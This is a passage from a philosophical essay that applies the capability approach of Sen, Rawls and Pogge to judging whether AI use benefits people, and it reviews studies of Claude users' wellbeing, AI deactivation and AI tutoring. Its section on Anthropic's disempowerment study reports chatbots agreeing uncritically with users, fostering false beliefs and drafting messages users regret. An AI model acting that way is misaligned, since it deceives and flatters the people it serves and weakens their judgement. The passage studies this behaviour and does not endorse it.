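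London and Heidari then add two standards for judging options. The first is a set of thresholds for basic capabilities, for which they use Nussbaum's list of ten. *Q\** is the part of *Q* that keeps a person above every threshold. The second is the person's considered goals. A function *v* scores each *b* separately on every goal, and a *b* is "maximal" if nothing else in *Q* scores at least as well on every goal and better on at least one.

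Suppose Leila cares about her career and her family, and each option is scored on those two goals in that order. Taking the job scores (3, 1), turning it down to look after her father scores (1, 3), and having the tutor finish her exercises scores (0, 1). The last option is worse than either of the others. The first two are both maximal because each does better than the other on one goal, and Leila can choose between them without anyone converting time with her father into pay.

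London and Heidari give two conditions that any interaction with a person must meet to be morally permissible:

1. If *Q\** contained something before, it must still contain something afterwards. The person must keep at least one way of living above all the thresholds.
2. For every maximal option she had before, she must afterwards have one that does at least as well on each of her goals.

An automated benefits system that wrongly cut off someone's only income could break the first condition by leaving her without food or shelter. Now suppose Leila's college required graduates to spend every evening for a year training with the tutor, and better-paid jobs followed. Her best career option would now score (5, 1), but she could no longer spend evenings with her father, and no option left in her set would match (1, 3). The college would have broken the second condition despite raising her likely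 pay. London and Heidari present both conditions as necessary but not sufficient for an interaction to be permissible.

London and Heidari set a higher standard for "meaningful benefit", and a system can meet it in two ways. It can improve *Q\**, above all by lifting someone over a threshold she couldn't reach before, as a system that finds earthquake victims under collapsed buildings might. Or it can advance her life plans by satisfying the second condition and also giving her something strictly better on her own goals. If Leila could do the extra training at any hour, she would keep (1, 3) and gain (5, 1), so the college would have given her a meaningful benefit. London and Heidari's own example is a small business owner who uses generative AI to build the web pages she needs.

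Anything less is only a weak benefit. They describe a voice-controlled speaker that lets people play music without picking up a phone. It adds an option to *Q*, but for many users it does nothing for their life plans. A system could easily have a hundred million active users and give most of them only this kind of benefit.

London and Heidari distinguish a person's passing preferences (*u*) from her considered goals (*v*). Usage data don't show which of the two she acted on, so the revealed-preference argument depends on the assumption that people have the self-control to act on their considered goals.

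The second condition looks too strict. London and Heidari count any change that another person or an AI system makes to someone's resources, characteristics or social conditions as an interaction. A baker who opens a shop across the road from another baker may end the only career his rival wants. A company that releases a good translation system may do the same to a translator, even if the system serves millions of people who could never afford one. Taken literally, the condition forbids both. London and Heidari acknowledge that their model includes no way to rank the interests of different people, and without one it can't be used to judge a system that helps some and displaces others. The condition works better as a way of finding out who has lost an important option than as a test that every product must pass.

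London and Heidari offer the model as a common vocabulary for ethicists and AI developers, not as a set of conditions for a computer to check automatically. They also use the model to define kinds of wrongful help, such as unjustified paternalism.

### From what matters to what to measure

Even if Sen is right that goods are only means, it doesn't follow that an evaluator should measure ends. The manager of a waterworks tests the water for chlorine every day rather than asking residents whether they have been ill, because the test is quick, she can act on the result at once, and people fall ill for many reasons unrelated to water. This isn't fetishism, since she values chlorine only because it protects people from disease.

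Suppose a third of the houses have lead pipes. Water that was safe at the plant is no longer safe in those kitchens, and the daily test doesn't show who is in danger. The pipes are a conversion factor, and they make the plant's figures misleading in the way Sen described. Instead of testing everyone's blood, the manager could test water at the tap or find out which houses have lead pipes. Differences between people can make a uniform count of means misleading, but counting means more carefully may solve the problem.

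Means can be reliable proxies for capabilities even when people differ in their power to convert them, if the evaluator knows how people differ and adjusts for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is too strict in saying that everyone must have the same power. Suppose students working in a second language need eighty hours to learn what others learn in forty. Forty hours is then a full course for Leila but half a course for Tomas, who is working in a second language, and the adjusted figures rank them correctly. But someone had to test what students could do to find out that they needed eighty and forty hours, and would have to test again if a new version of the tutor gave away more answers. Evaluators therefore need to measure capabilities some of the time, even if they count hours for the rest.

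Use can often be measured more precisely than learning. Suppose a company gives two versions of a tutor to fifty students each, and 60% of one group pass the exam compared with 50% of the other. The standard error of that difference is about ten percentage points, so the gap could easily be chance. With a million users, the company could measure the difference in hours of use almost exactly. If hours and learning rise together, it should probably rely on the hours. But if students spend longer with the version that does their exercises for them, more precise data on hours will only make the company more confident in the wrong choice.

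An evaluator also needs a legitimate reason to look into people's lives. Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities covers religion, political activity and sexual satisfaction, and few people would want a chatbot company to investigate how they were doing on all ten. A government has more right to ask about some of them, but hardly about all.

Sen ended the lecture by saying that his objections to the rival theories didn't depend on accepting basic capabilities as the alternative. To recommend that a particular evaluator measure capabilities, one must also show that the available counts of means would mislead it, that it can measure capabilities well enough to do better, and that doing so is part of its job. This is easy to show for Leila and Tomas's college, since its students differ greatly in their free time and command of the language, it already examines them, and its job is to teach them a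 trade. It would be much harder to show for a company whose billion users ask about everything from rashes to cake recipes.

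## The case for counting resources, and the dispute with Sen

A government has more right than a chatbot company to ask how people's lives are going. But Rawls thought that even a government should judge its institutions by citizens' shares of primary goods, which are easier to observe. These goods include the social bases of self-respect, which are public arrangements, such as equal citizenship, that help people feel they are worth as much as anyone else.

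Rawls wanted citizens to have more than formal rights. His two principles of justice have four parts. Lowry (2018) explains in *Sen's Capability Critique* that one part secures equal basic liberties and the other three give those liberties worth. These three require that citizens have a fair chance of political influence, that equally talented and motivated people have similar prospects whatever class they grew up in, and that economic inequalities benefit the worst-off (the difference principle). A citizen who may vote but can't afford the journey to the polling station would probably have a complaint under Rawls's theory as well as Sen's.

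### Why Rawls chose primary goods

People in a free society disagree about how to live. A monk and a stockbroker might each think the other is wasting his life, yet both have a use for freedom of conscience, legal protection and some income. A state that compares only their shares of these all-purpose means doesn't have to judge which man lives better.

Rawls also wanted a public criterion, one that citizens can apply and check together, because the state will use force to uphold the rules based on it. Anyone can read a statute or a table of incomes, but officials would need private facts about health and talent to find out what each person could do with an income, and people would dispute the results.

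Rawls also favored counting resources because he thought people must fit their aims to a fair share. If Leila is content with beer and her cousin has acquired a taste for vintage champagne, the cousin may need far more money to be equally satisfied, but he can't ask Leila to pay the difference.

This last reason counts against equalising satisfaction, but not against Sen's view. Pogge argues in *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?* that capabilities don't depend on a person's particular aims, so the cousin isn't less capable because his tastes are expensive. Pogge sides with Rawls, but he also rejects the argument from disagreement about the good life. Being able to eat properly and get about is useful to both monks and stockbrokers, while a list of resources can favour some ways of life if it includes, say, opera tickets. That leaves the demand for a public criterion as Rawls's best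 reason for preferring primary goods to capabilities.

Rawls replied to Sen in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001) that primary goods already take account of basic capabilities, because he chose them by asking what citizens need to exercise two "moral powers", the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue an idea of a good life. He assumed that everyone has these powers to at least the minimum degree needed to cooperate with others over a lifetime. Above that minimum, he thought, differences in talent create no claim to extra goods as long as people compete for positions on fair terms.

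Illness or an accident can push someone below the minimum for a time. Rawls answered that a legislature could guarantee medical care once it knew how common various illnesses were and what treatment cost. Two citizens with the same guarantee have equal shares, even if one later breaks a hip and uses $60,000 of care while the other uses none. But Rawls set aside people whose disabilities are too severe for them ever to take part in social cooperation, so his answer works better for temporary conditions than for the most serious lifelong ones.

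### How little separates the two sides

Sen often illustrates his case with differences that an income figure would miss. Pogge argues that a careful resourcist can take account of most of them:

| Difference between people | What a resourcist can do |
|---|---|
| Girls get less of the family's food than boys | Compare the shares of individuals, not households |
| Taking part in social life costs more in a rich country | Count relative as well as absolute income |
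| Some districts have more crime or pollution | Count safety and other public goods as resources |
| Some climates are harsher | Subtract the cost of heating and warm clothes |
| Pregnant women need more food | Count the needs of the unborn child |
| Needs change with age | Compare whole lives, not single years |
| Childhood hunger has stunted someone's growth | Demand compensation from the institutions that allowed it |

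Resourcists haven't always taken such care. Pogge notes that Rawls's criterion would rank someone who earns $910 a month selling fast food in Alaska above someone who earns $900 for the same work in San Diego, although the Alaskan has to buy a heavy coat. Correcting this still means counting resources, but more carefully.

Pogge thinks the only deep disagreement between resourcists and capability theorists is over how to treat differences in body and mind that social institutions did little to cause, because they come from genes, luck or a person's own choices. Resourcists measure everyone's share by what human beings in general need, while capability theorists adjust each person's share for how well that person can convert resources into functionings.

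Even here, a resourcist can object to how society treats a disabled person. Pogge's example is a city whose traffic lights have no sound. Blind pedestrians benefit less from the lights than everyone else, so the city might owe them free guide dogs as compensation. If it adds sound to the lights, it may no longer owe them the dogs, even though they still can't get around as easily as sighted people. A capability theorist who wanted everyone to be equally mobile would ask the city to do more.

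Pogge also thinks Sen's main argument is circular. Sen shows that people with equal resources can have unequal capabilities, but resourcists already know that and deny that justice requires correcting it. Someone who converts resources poorly can say that he didn't choose his body, but someone who converts them well can reply that she didn't choose hers either, and ask why she should give up resources to compensate him. Each complaint makes sense only to someone who has already decided whether to compare capabilities or resources.

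Rawls tested principles by imagining people who choose them without knowing who they will turn out to be. Pogge concedes that such people would want extra resources for the badly endowed, since any of them might turn out to be both sickly and poor. He avoids this conclusion only by rejecting the thought experiment, partly because the people in it would consider what each person receives and ignore whether institutions caused their hardship. Followers of Rawls who keep the thought experiment therefore need a different answer to Sen.

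### Stigma, cost and the missing index

Pogge's most distinctive objection is that compensating people for poor natural endowments stigmatizes them. Suppose a woman who can't walk claims extra resources on these grounds. According to Pogge, she can't just point to her legs, because the people who would pay have weaknesses too, such as a poor memory or a tendency to depression. She has to show that she is worse endowed overall, and the state has to agree in public. Many disability groups resist this label, partly because officials could also use it to give disabled people lower priority for scarce medical treatment. Pogge would prefer a society that regards people as different without ranking them as better or worse.

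Pogge also fears that compensation would have no limit. If justice requires raising the lowest capabilities as far as possible, or up to a threshold that some people can never reach, society would have to keep spending as long as another dollar would help. He imagines a man with a fast metabolism who needs 50% more food than his five companions. Producing the extra food takes six hours of work a day, and the man tells each companion to do one of those hours as a matter of justice. Pogge finds this demand implausible. If the man couldn't survive by his own work, decent people would feed him out of solidarity, not because he had a right to their labour.

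Compensation would also require an index that nobody has supplied. People would have to agree on which capabilities count, how to measure them, how much weight each deserves and how much a given natural endowment contributes. Sen replies that a partial ranking is often enough. Pogge answers that a tax system needs amounts. A partial ranking might establish that Farid is worse off than Ines, but not how much Ines should pay him. Even the ranking can be doubtful. Pogge asks whether justice required able-bodied clerks to pay for the mobility of Stephen Hawking, who was severely disabled but had extraordinary gifts.

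Evaluators may be unable to observe some of the facts they need. Pogge writes a worker's contribution as *C = L × H × N*, where *L* is the time she works, *H* is how hard she works and *N* is the quality of her natural endowments. Suppose an evaluator wants to reward effort but not talent, and sees that a worker produces $20 of value an hour. She is working at half her capacity if she could produce $40, but at a fifth of it if she could produce $100. The evaluator can't tell which is true from her output, and a scheme that paid for effort would give her a reason to hide her talent. Pogge uses the example to defend Rawls's rougher comparison of income and time worked.

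Pogge also criticizes the United Nations' Human Development Index, which Sen helped to devise and which combines life expectancy, education and income. He argues that a government that wants to raise its literacy score has a reason to teach the easiest pupils first and neglect those with learning disabilities, who are among the people the capability approach is supposed to help. The index also makes economic inequality look small. In the figures Pogge uses, average income in the United States was 77 times that in India. Adjusting for prices reduced the ratio to 14.5, and the index's logarithmic scale reduced it further, to 1.83.

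These criticisms are strong against the index but weak against capabilities, because the problems come from averaging and rescaling. An AI tutoring programme that reports only its average exam score has the same reason to neglect slow learners. It would not have that reason if it reported how many of its weakest pupils had learnt to read.

### Three replies to Pogge

In *Justifying the capabilities approach to justice*, Anderson (2010) defends capabilities as a public criterion. She argues that capabilities are objective, unlike satisfaction, and that they concern people's ends, while resources are only means. She also thinks they are a better guide for public services. For example, giving every pupil the same budget doesn't show a school system which pupils can read.

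Anderson argues that justice requires the capabilities people need to function as equal citizens in a democracy, such as being able to enter a courthouse. She doesn't want the state to compensate people for every missing talent, because some, like singing well, aren't needed for equal citizenship. She also emphasises harms that extra resources can't cure. If people shun a man because of a facial scar, a larger income doesn't make them treat him as an equal.

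Pogge had already attacked an earlier version of Anderson's view. Anderson had suggested that the state might pay for plastic surgery where prejudice against people's looks is impossible to remove, and Pogge imagines the official letter, addressed "Dear Naturally Disfavored". The surgery is a hard case for Anderson, but a courthouse ramp is much easier, because a woman in a wheelchair only has to prove that she can't get in, not that her memory, looks and talents are also inferior. Pogge's objection about stigma is therefore much stronger against equalising capabilities overall than against setting a separate threshold for each. Separate thresholds also need fewer weights, at least when there is enough money to meet them all.

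Another reply is that Pogge himself relies on capabilities. In his example, a city gives everyone the same traffic lights. To see that the lights treat blind people unfairly, an inspector has to ask whether blind people can use them to cross safely, which is a question about capability. Similarly, suppose a village must choose between a nutritious crop and a tastier one that would leave a man with a fast metabolism undernourished. On Pogge's principles, the choice could be unfair to him, but nobody could tell without asking what he would be able to do on each diet.

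This reply succeeds against anyone who thinks resources are enough to reveal unfair treatment. It doesn't quite make Pogge a capability theorist, because he accepts that facts about capabilities can be evidence. If many people above the official poverty line are malnourished, he says, the line may be too low or families may be sharing food unequally. He also thinks a list like Nussbaum's can help in deciding which resources people need. But he rejects a duty of justice to keep compensating people once society has treated them equally.

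Kelleher (2013), in *Capabilities versus Resources*, thinks the two sides are closer than they seem, because both care about what people can do and be. They disagree about which duties belong to justice, so that a state may enforce them, and which belong to humanity or solidarity.

Kelleher gives resourcism a better argument than the complaint about cost. In Kelleher's example, three children spend months making a flute together. One can play it, and another has no other toys. Giving each child equal time with the flute still seems fair, although they will get very different things from it. This suggests that people who produce something together can have a claim to a share of the product itself, so Anderson's preference for ends over means doesn't settle the matter. But as Kelleher says, a claim based on contribution doesn't show that need is irrelevant to justice.

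On limitless cost, Kelleher distinguishes a duty to eliminate a shortfall from a duty to respond to it with due concern. A society can take a citizen's disability seriously, spend a good deal on it and then stop because other needs are pressing too. Pogge allows in a footnote that some rule of this kind might strike a better balance, and he says in his work on human rights that a right to aid may be real without being unlimited. Kelleher doesn't say exactly how much concern is due, but many duties of justice are vague in this way. For example, no sharp line separates the risk imposed by sober drivers from that imposed by drunk ones, yet hardly anyone thinks this bars the state from banning drunk driving.

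Kelleher's proposal answers the objection about cost but not the one about the index. A legislature that owes people "due concern" still has to set budgets, and citizens may find it hard to check whether it has shown enough. Counting some resources publicly is therefore useful, even if justice is about capabilities.

### Rawls and a text-messaging app

*Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard, 2020) applies the dispute to algorithms. It compares measures of justice by how sensitive they are to differences between people and how easily the public can understand and check them. AI fairness researchers often compare groups by a single number, such as how accurate a model's predictions are for each group. Lundgard argues that this number resembles a resource. It is easy to check, but it doesn't measure what people can do with the predictions.

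One of Lundgard's cases is a hiring website that sends timed tests to promising applicants. Suppose it sends extra tests to disabled people to make up for past discrimination. If the tests don't work with screen readers, which read web pages aloud, some blind applicants will receive more tests and still have no real chance of a job, even though a count of tests sent would show progress.

Lundgard also examines an attempt to apply Rawls's difference principle to software that suggests the next word in a text message. The researchers treated accuracy as the resource and tried to maximise it for the worst-served group. If one model predicts standard American English with 80% accuracy and African-American English with 60%, while another achieves 74% and 68%, the principle favours the second. Lundgard warns that some speakers of African-American English might find its suggestions insulting rather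 than helpful. The researchers had tested their software on anonymous online workers, whom they asked to write as if they spoke one variety or the other. Nobody therefore knew whether the extra accuracy was a benefit, though Lundgard's criticism does not show that it did any harm.

Blaming Rawls for this would be unfair. Lundgard notes that the researchers skipped his principles about liberty and opportunity, which take priority over the difference principle, and replaced his broad list of primary goods with one technical score. Lundgard also doubts that a theory of a just society suits a messaging app at all.

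Lundgard's alternative is to let the people a system affects choose the relevant capabilities and how to measure them, and then to improve the system until everyone reaches a baseline. For the hiring site, they might choose the ability to finish the test and to reach a human recruiter. Lundgard hopes this process would also make the measure public. That would help citizens understand why officials chose it, but outsiders would still need a way to verify the results.

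### What the dispute implies for AI

Rawls, Sen and Pogge were not writing about chatbots, so any verdict on AI drawn from their dispute is an inference. The inference is fairly safe for Farid, who speaks a dialect that the free chatbots don't work in. His schools taught in another language, public libraries kept few texts in his dialect, and the housing office may buy a chatbot without testing it in that dialect. Institutions caused much of his disadvantage, so a resourcist can condemn it in the same way as silent traffic lights. A resourcist also has no reason to accept an access metric that counts him as served because he shares a phone, since a chatbot he can't understand is hardly a resource for him.

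The two sides disagree about people who would have difficulty even with fair schooling and a well-designed tool. Suppose a public college has 800 hours of teachers' time for twenty students, or forty hours each. Mira had the same schooling as the others and works just as hard, but she learns slowly and would need 120 hours to qualify. Giving her that much would leave the other nineteen with just under 36 hours each, and a few of them might fail. Pogge would probably say that she is entitled to only forty hours as a matter of justice. A capability theorist who counts having a trade as part of the minimum would give her the 120. Kelleher's view would allow an amount in between, such as sixty hours, which would take about one hour from each of the others.

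An AI tutor could narrow this disagreement. Giving Mira another eighty hours with one would probably cost the college little and take no teaching time from anyone else. She could also have them without being officially judged slow, which would reduce the stigma. The cost and stigma would return if she needed a human teacher, or if someone had to rebuild the tutor at great expense for a rare disability.

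A larger doubt is that this dispute concerns the basic institutions of a society and may not apply to AI products at all. In Sen's story, Annapurna can give a job to only one of three poor labourers, and has reason to choose the one who would spend the wages on curing an illness. Pogge replies that even if she should choose that labourer, nothing follows about how a state should design its taxes, because different principles may apply to personal choices and to institutions.

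That reply also limits where Pogge's own objections apply. A foundation comparing two AI tutors doesn't tax anyone, rank citizens by their natural gifts or decide what they are entitled to. Worries about stigma, limitless compensation and a complete index therefore give it little reason to judge the tutors by hours of use rather than by testing what students have learnt.

The dispute applies more directly once a government builds an AI system into its institutions. If a housing office takes applications only through a chatbot, the chatbot helps determine whether citizens can claim what the law promises them. Citizens therefore need a standard they can check. For each language and each common disability, the office could publish the share of people trying to apply who succeed without help. Pogge could accept that figure as evidence of whether the office treats people equally, and Anderson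 as evidence of what people are able to do.

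## Whether people who use AI more live better

A housing office can count the people who finish an application, but a company with a general-purpose chatbot has no outcome that definite to count, and it often treats growth in use as a sign that people are benefiting. That inference is sound only if use and benefit are linked. Researchers have looked for a link by comparing heavy users with light ones, taking AI away from people who rely on it, and giving some students a tool that others lack.

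### Heavy and light users of Claude

*Wellbeing and AI use*, which Anthropic published on December 2, 2026, is about hours of use. Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March, surveyed 624 of them again in September, and compared their answers with its logs of their use. Participants rated their satisfaction with life, how capable they felt, how well they knew their own minds, and how close they were to other people. Just under 70% said life was going well or very well, about the same share as in the general public.

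Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026) found that the amount people used Claude.ai, the ordinary chat service, was almost unrelated to any of these ratings. This held for active minutes, active days, number of conversations and time since joining, even among the heaviest users. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means that two measures don't rise or fall together. With about 2,000 people, chance alone would seldom produce a correlation above 0.04, so the sample was large enough to reveal even a modest link.

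Anthropic also asked whether people used AI on purpose and felt in control of how much they used it, which it calls "intentionality". Of the participants, 86% described using AI as a deliberate choice, although 38% admitted that they sometimes reached for it out of habit. More deliberate users scored higher on all four measures of wellbeing. Squaring each correlation gives the share of the differences between people's ratings that goes along with differences in intentionality:

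| Measure of wellbeing | Correlation with intentionality | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | 0.36 | 13% |
| Relationships | 0.29 | 8% |
| Felt capability | 0.21 | 4% |
| Life satisfaction | 0.17 | 3% |

These links are modest, and the comparison with hours may overstate them. Hours come from a log, but the same people rated both their intentionality and their wellbeing in the same survey. Anyone inclined to describe themselves favourably will score high on both. People who say they control their use of AI are also describing how well they manage their own decisions, which overlaps with self-knowledge. The logs cover only Claude, so someone who uses Claude twice a week and ChatGPT all day would look like a light user.

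Heavier users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reported slightly higher life satisfaction and felt slightly more capable. Perhaps an extra hour with a programming tool more often produces finished work. It is equally possible that programmers with secure, interesting jobs have more reason to use it.

Among the people who answered twice, felt capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale, and it was the only one of the four measures to fall significantly. It fell by 0.27 among 18- to 24-year-olds, one in four of whom reported that a skill had deteriorated because of AI. But 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that 80% of those interviewed about their skills thought they had improved one or gained a new one.

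Heavier use of Claude doesn't seem to explain the drop in confidence. People whose use rose over the six months felt slightly more capable, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026). Anthropic suggests that the time of year may have contributed, because many young people start a course or a new job in September and may feel less sure of themselves. Anthropic had no comparison group of similar people who don't use AI, so nobody can tell whether the confidence of non-users would have dropped too.

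Only 28% of the original participants answered the second survey. The fall was measured in the same 624 people at both dates, so a change in who answered can't have produced it. But those 624 may differ from the 1,568 who dropped out. People who had given up Claude or had a bad experience with it had little reason to fill in another survey from its maker.

Anthropic also wrote its own questions. Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, told Al Jazeera that it would have been "fairly easy to employ psychometrically validated measures", meaning questions that psychologists have already tested. He also doubted whether the findings apply to other people. Badly worded questions usually weaken correlations, so the link between hours and wellbeing could be stronger than it appeared. But the wording can't have hidden every correlation, because the answers varied with intentionality.

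Anthropic also has a financial interest in finding that heavy use does no harm, because it earns money when people use Claude. Faisal reports that Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, noted this conflict but said the findings matched his own observations. Anthropic has written that the analyses AI companies publish "often answer the lab's questions" rather than those of outside researchers. It has piloted a programme in which three outside institutions ran their own studies of Claude usage data, and a similar arrangement would make its findings on wellbeing more credible.

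### What a weak correlation can hide

The study compared only people who used Claude more with people who used it less, so using Claude could still be worthwhile despite the lack of a correlation. A person with three smoke alarms may be hardly safer than a person with one, but the first alarm still matters. If people got most of the benefit of a chatbot from their first few questions each week, light users would do about as well as heavy ones, and both might do better than people who don't use one.

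People's circumstances can also hide an effect of AI use. Suppose one group has steady jobs and would rate their lives at 7 out of 10 without AI. They use it for an hour a week, and it makes no difference to them. Another group has just lost their jobs and would rate their lives at 5 without AI. They use it for ten hours a week to find vacancies and prepare for interviews, and this raises their rating to 7. Heavy and light users now give the same rating, even though AI has helped the heavy users a great deal.

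The survey could show the same pattern even if heavy use were harmful. The heavy users might be unusually cheerful people who would otherwise have rated their lives at 9, but rated them at 7 because of late nights with a chatbot.

The weak correlation does undermine the use of hours to judge who has benefited, or by how much. An evaluator who ranked the people in this example by hours would put the unemployed group far ahead of the others and happen to be right about who gained. With the cheerful group, the evaluator would rank the people who had been harmed highest. The evaluator couldn't tell which group was which from hours alone.

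Some studies have found that people who use AI more are worse off. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* describes research by Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao, Jeffrey Hancock and colleagues on users of Character.AI, which offers companion chatbots. Reported wellbeing was lower among people who chatted more often. Faisal also cites a Harvard-led study from January 2026, in which daily AI users were 30% more likely to experience moderate depression. These results don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's, since talking to a companion chatbot is very different from asking Claude to fix a spreadsheet. The same question about causes applies here, because unhappy people may turn to chatbots for comfort.

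### Two weeks without AI

To find out how AI affects its users, researchers have to change how much people use it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least fifteen minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and randomly assigned each person to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. A browser extension blocked more than thirty assistants and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

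Random assignment keeps loneliness, a demanding job or a gloomy temperament from affecting which group a person joins. The two groups therefore start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If they later differ by more than chance would explain, the longer break from AI is the likely cause. Asking the comparison group to stop for one day, rather than letting them continue as usual, also made people less likely to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

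The two-week break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations more than the one-day break. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a reduction of that size would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The true effect could plausibly be between about 0.01 and 0.19. Two weeks after the experiment, when people could use AI again, the estimated difference was 0.16.

The people who stopped for two weeks also met others in person more often and felt better supported. Some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking a chatbot. But Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on mood, broader psychological wellbeing, or how long people worked.

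This result matters for user counts as well as hours. If AI made a large difference to how its users feel, losing it for two weeks should have made them feel noticeably worse. A company with a billion users therefore has little reason to claim that a billion people feel better. Those users may still be better off in other ways. Zhao and colleagues recorded how long people worked but not how much they got done, and someone without AI could write half as many job applications in the same number of hours and feel no different after two weeks.

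Daily hours of AI use also did not predict how much less lonely people became after giving it up, but the effect was larger for those who had had their accounts longer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long-standing users may have built AI more deeply into their routines.

The experiment has several limits:

- It included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, or roughly $170 a month. The minority who would refuse even $500, and who account for much of AI's estimated value, were probably missing.
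- Of the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, who stood to earn much less. If the least lonely members of the one-day group were the ones who left, the longer break would look more effective than it was. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for dropouts, but they could adjust only for differences they had recorded.
- About 19% of those who completed the two-week arm used AI during the break, which probably made the measured effect smaller.
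- Zhao and colleagues recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, so a smaller effect on wellbeing could easily have escaped them.

In the follow-up survey, people who had stopped using AI for two weeks felt more competent than the others, by 0.18 standard deviations. This contrasts with Anthropic's study, in which people whose use had risen felt slightly more capable. The experiment is better evidence about causes, but the difference had not appeared at the end of the break, and nearly 30% of participants didn't answer the follow-up. Someone should repeat the experiment before anyone concludes much from it.

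People who kept using AI could still have called an aunt for a recipe, and they could also have got one more quickly from a chatbot. Their capability sets may therefore have been larger even though they were lonelier. If so, the break from AI changed people's functionings more than their capabilities.

That reading assumes the aunt will still be available. If everyone in the family gets recipes from a chatbot, she may stop cooking for visitors or spend her evenings on something else. A nephew who wants her company can't restore the family's habits alone, so he may lose the chance to spend time with her because of his relatives' use of AI as well as his own. An experiment that takes AI away from one person while his relatives keep it can't measure this loss.

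### Giving students a tutor

Education offers a more direct test because schools can assess what pupils have learnt. In *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low report a randomised trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils who had the learning platform Khan Academy made similarly small gains with or without an AI tutor. Those who had the tutor seldom used it.

An access metric would have shown that the schools had successfully provided AI tutoring. A usage metric would have shown that something was wrong well before any test results came in, which supports tracking use to catch failures early. But the average result doesn't show how much the tutor could help a pupil who used it regularly.

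Suppose a school gives an AI tutor to 100 pupils and only ten use it, gaining 0.30 standard deviations each. The average gain across all 100 is 0.03, so the tutor appears almost useless. If the tutor did nothing for the other ninety, an evaluator can recover the users' gain by dividing 0.03 by the 10% of pupils who used it. She can't simply compare users with non-users, because the users may have been keener from the start.

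Liu and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 30 instructors at a US university, reported in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (2026). Comparing sections of the same course, they found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which on a bell curve would move a student from the middle to about the 36th percentile. A university that reported only how many students had the tutor would have presented the wider access as progress, despite the lower grades.

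The number of instructors matters because a few unusual classes could shift the average. Grades are also an imperfect measure of skill, since they can reflect coursework and an instructor's standards. Still, a fall of this size is a strong reason not to treat access as a benefit in itself. Access needn't be harmful either, since pupils in Sierra Leone gained from using Google's Gemini tutor in lessons led by their teachers. Counting the students with access would not have predicted which of these programmes helped.

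### Conversations that people liked

Continued use would be better evidence of benefit if people stopped using whatever did them no good, but that requires them to notice when AI has misled them. In *Who's in Charge?*, published by Anthropic in January 2026, Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied conversations in which users might not notice. They analysed about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. After filtering out purely technical conversations, they used a Claude model to rate each of the rest for its potential to disempower the user, and they checked the method against human ratings.

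Sharma and colleagues consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not truly their own, or their actions go against their values. If a man asks whether his wife is manipulating him and the chatbot agrees without question, he may come to believe something false about his marriage. If it also tells him to put his own safety before talking to her, he may adopt a priority he doesn't really hold. If he then sends her an angry message the chatbot wrote, he may regret it.

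Anthropic found that about one in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to lead the user to false beliefs. One in 2,100 had severe potential to distort the user's value judgements, and one in 6,000 had severe potential to lead the user to act against their own values. Milder potential for each type appeared in between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, a rate of one in 1,300 would mean about 7,700 severe cases daily. Rates were highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and almost no cases appeared in those about software development.

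These figures measure risk, because a transcript rarely shows what a person later believed or did. The man might show the angry message to a friend and delete it. The rates also come from a model's judgement of whether someone's values are really his own, and even people who know him well might disagree about that.

In a separate sample of Claude.ai conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than the rest. Ratings were lower than usual when users appeared to have adopted value judgements that weren't their own or acted against their values. Some users wrote that they regretted sending messages Claude had drafted. But users who appeared to have accepted false beliefs and acted on them still rated the conversations favourably.

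This partly supports the revealed-preference argument. A person who sends the wrong message to a friend soon gets an angry reply and may think less of the chatbot, but someone who comes to believe in a conspiracy may interpret everything that follows as further proof, so experience won't correct the belief. The evidence is clearly limited, because people who press the feedback buttons may differ from other users and are more likely to press them after an especially good or bad conversation.

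The behaviour that worries Sharma and colleagues can even raise usage metrics. In one pattern they describe, people asked an AI for romantic messages to send word for word and kept returning for more, sometimes through more than a hundred exchanges in a conversation, without learning to manage romantic conversations themselves. Judged by the number of messages they sent to the AI, these people would seem exceptionally well served.

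Disempowerment in this sense is different from a lack of capability. Sharma and colleagues write that their measure "concerns outcomes, not capacities", and they accept that even a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he sees it accurately and acts on his own values. Sen would object that the prisoner has few opportunities, however clearly he thinks. Conversely, a wealthy man who lets a chatbot run his love life may have a large capability set but make choices from it that he later regrets. An evaluator who cares about both freedom and good judgement has to assess them separately.

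### Feeling better and being able to do more

Studies of wellbeing can't show how much AI expands people's capabilities, because people may feel better or worse without any change in what they can do. Suppose free chatbots start to understand Farid's dialect, so he can now read his landlord's letters and respond to an eviction threat. He is delighted for a month, but a year later he is used to it and rates his life as he did before. A survey of life satisfaction would show no lasting gain, although he can still respond to an eviction threat.

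Felt capability is misleading for a different reason. Tomas may feel more able after forty hours of watching a tutor solve his exercises correctly, until he has to trace a fault without the tutor. Leila may become less confident during a good course even as her work improves, because she is learning how many mistakes are possible in wiring a house. The fall in confidence among Anthropic's younger participants could therefore reflect lost skill, a harder course or a more accurate view of what they had yet to learn.

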